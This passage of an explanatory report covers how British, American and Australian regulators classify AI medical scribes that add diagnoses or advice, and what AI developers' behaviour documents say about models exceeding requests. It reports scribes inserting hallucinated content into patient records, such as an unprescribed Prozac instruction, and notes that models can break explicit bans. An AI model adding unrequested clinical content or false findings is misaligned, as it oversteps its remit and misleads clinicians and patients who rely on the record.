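In April 2025, NHS England, which runs England's health service, published guidance that classed scribes as medical devices if they summarised as well as transcribed, according to PharmiWeb. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, has since taken a narrower view. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, software intended only to transcribe and summarise consultations is not a device. Software that only drafts letters for a clinician to review, or suggests codes based on terms that somebody explicitly mentioned, is not a device either.

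A scribe that offers diagnoses or treatment options as "insights" is a medical device, even with a disclaimer. The MHRA's examples are nearly the same as the TGA's, and both include a summariser that becomes a device because of how it is advertised.

A scribe that provides a diagnosis by itself, or information meant to be decisive for one, falls into class IIa under the British rules, so an independent approved body has to certify it. The MHRA says this may include software that estimates the probability of a disease from a consultation, if clinicians are meant to rely on the estimate when they choose treatment. A vendor may therefore still need certification if its scribe writes "80% chance of migraine" instead of "migraine".

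The MHRA deals with accidental additions more directly than the TGA does. It recognises that generative AI may go beyond its purpose unprompted, for instance by adding hallucinated information, and says that "unintended outputs do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". A stray "Migraine" would therefore not make a summariser a medical device. But the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against known hazards such as hallucination, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product. The word "inherently" also leaves room for exceptions, so a company that knew its summariser routinely added diagnoses, and let users depend on them, would have a weaker defence than one whose product rarely added them.

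#### Who deals with the accidents?

Hospitals and clinicians bear much of the responsibility for scribes outside the device rules. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns buyers that language models may introduce new functions unintentionally, and that users may prompt a product to do more than its maker intended. Suppliers should describe their safeguards against users getting the software to suggest diagnoses or point out missing parts of a consultation.

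That second safeguard needs careful wording. The MHRA allows an administrative scribe to check for potentially missing data, which seems to cover a field marked "allergies: not stated". A prompt such as "You should have asked about double vision" is closer to clinical advice, because it relies on a judgement about what a good consultation for this patient would include.

NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England does only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. Hospital boards should make sure that staff are trained, someone monitors the risks, and new features don't change a product's legal status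 unnoticed.

BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who object that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The objection has some force, since no published study has established how often doctors catch an added diagnosis. Classifying summarisers as devices would mainly require makers to produce evidence about how well their products work and to monitor them after release, but it would not by itself make doctors better at finding errors.

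A month after the ruling, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England published a warning about errors in patients' records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the health service in England was using 27 different scribes, none of them regulated as a medical device. One note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A scribe with an "insights" feature that produced this added treatment instruction would be a medical device, but under the MHRA's guidance, a summariser that produces it by mistake does not become one. Healthwatch did not measure an error rate, so the cases it collected show the kind of error that reaches patients but not how common it is.

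### America asks whether the doctor can check the reasoning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws the line differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

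In the United States, software that suggests a diagnosis isn't automatically a medical device. According to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, output such as a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms) can fall outside the device rules when it supports a professional's decision.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software that gives a single recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the agency chooses not to enforce requirements that may technically apply. But the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on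 Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

That leaves some uncertainty for vendors of AI scribes. If a doctor orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers, a vendor might argue that "peptic ulcer disease" is the only sensible suggestion, while another doctor might want reflux on the list. The vendor would have to decide how many diagnoses were appropriate to know whether the policy covered its product.

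The revised guidance is about decision support in general. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI. The paper also says it was unusual for the FDA to make such changes without asking for public comment.

The American approach helps readers of notes by favouring software that shows the basis for its suggestions, such as a box that lists migraine alongside the symptoms that point to it. An unexplained "Migraine" in the Assessment gives the doctor no basis to review, and may not even look like a recommendation. But the American conditions, like the Australian and British rules, refer to what the software is intended to do, so they are a better guide to designing a suggestion feature than to dealing with a summariser that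 makes things up.

### What AI developers ask of their models

The companies that build language models have their own rules about going beyond a request. These rules cover general assistants, not scribes in particular, but many scribes run on the same models.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and to address what the user evidently wants without overstepping. When editing or translating, a model should not change parts of a text that nobody asked it to change. In a conversation, it may suggest improvements beyond the request, as long as the user can easily see what changed. When the output goes straight into another program, it should normally match exactly what was specified. OpenAI also wants its models to volunteer relevant information that the user didn't ask for, within limits.

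Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks its model Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goals and unstated standards behind them. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, and stay within the scope of what they have asked and authorised. It should also share relevant information by default, though other considerations can outweigh this.

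Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. THE Journal reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The requirement is mainly about authority, but if a scribe's instructions banned unstated content, it would mean leaving a field empty rather than inventing an entry. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

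### Where the aims conflict

None of these documents justifies writing "Neurological examination normal" after a telephone call. That entry is false, and both OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to be honest. Inferences and advice are harder to judge, because one aim can support adding something while another supports leaving it out.

Suppose Ms Hart's doctor had said nothing about the cause of the headaches and had asked for a complete SOAP note. An Assessment normally contains a diagnosis, so a model following that unstated standard might write "Migraine", while one that prioritised the doctor's right to make her own decisions would leave the diagnosis to her. Leaving it to her is better for a record, but the word "complete" gives the model some reason to add a diagnosis, so a vendor that doesn't want one added should say so in its instructions.

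Volunteering information raises a different problem. Suppose Ms Hart had also mentioned taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the doctor had not commented on it. Ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. A careful assistant would tell the doctor this, whereas a faithful summariser would only record both drugs.

The two aims are compatible if the software can send the doctor a separate message. The note then remains a record of the call, and the doctor can decide whether to ring Ms Hart back. If the note is the only place the model can write, the warning may end up in the Plan as "Advised to stop ibuprofen", and the next reader will think Ms Hart has already heard it.

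The separate message can also conflict with the device rules. A feature that warns doctors to change a patient's treatment is suggesting treatment, so it would probably be a medical device in Australia and Britain. In the United States, it might qualify for the exemption if it showed the doctor why the combination was dangerous. A vendor that wanted to keep its scribe administrative would have to turn such warnings off, even though the underlying model could produce them and they might prevent harm. Regulators have a reason to accept that loss, because a feature that sometimes gives good warnings may also give bad ones, and nobody has been required to test it.

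In practice, the vendor's instructions determine much of what a model may add. OpenAI and Anthropic both let businesses that build on their models restrict what the models do, so a vendor can forbid unstated diagnoses or reserve a separate field for them. The developers' documents describe how models should behave but not how reliably they do so, and the experiments with prompts show that a model can break even an explicit ban. A new version of the underlying model may also follow the same instruction differently. NHS England advises hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the vendor updates the model.
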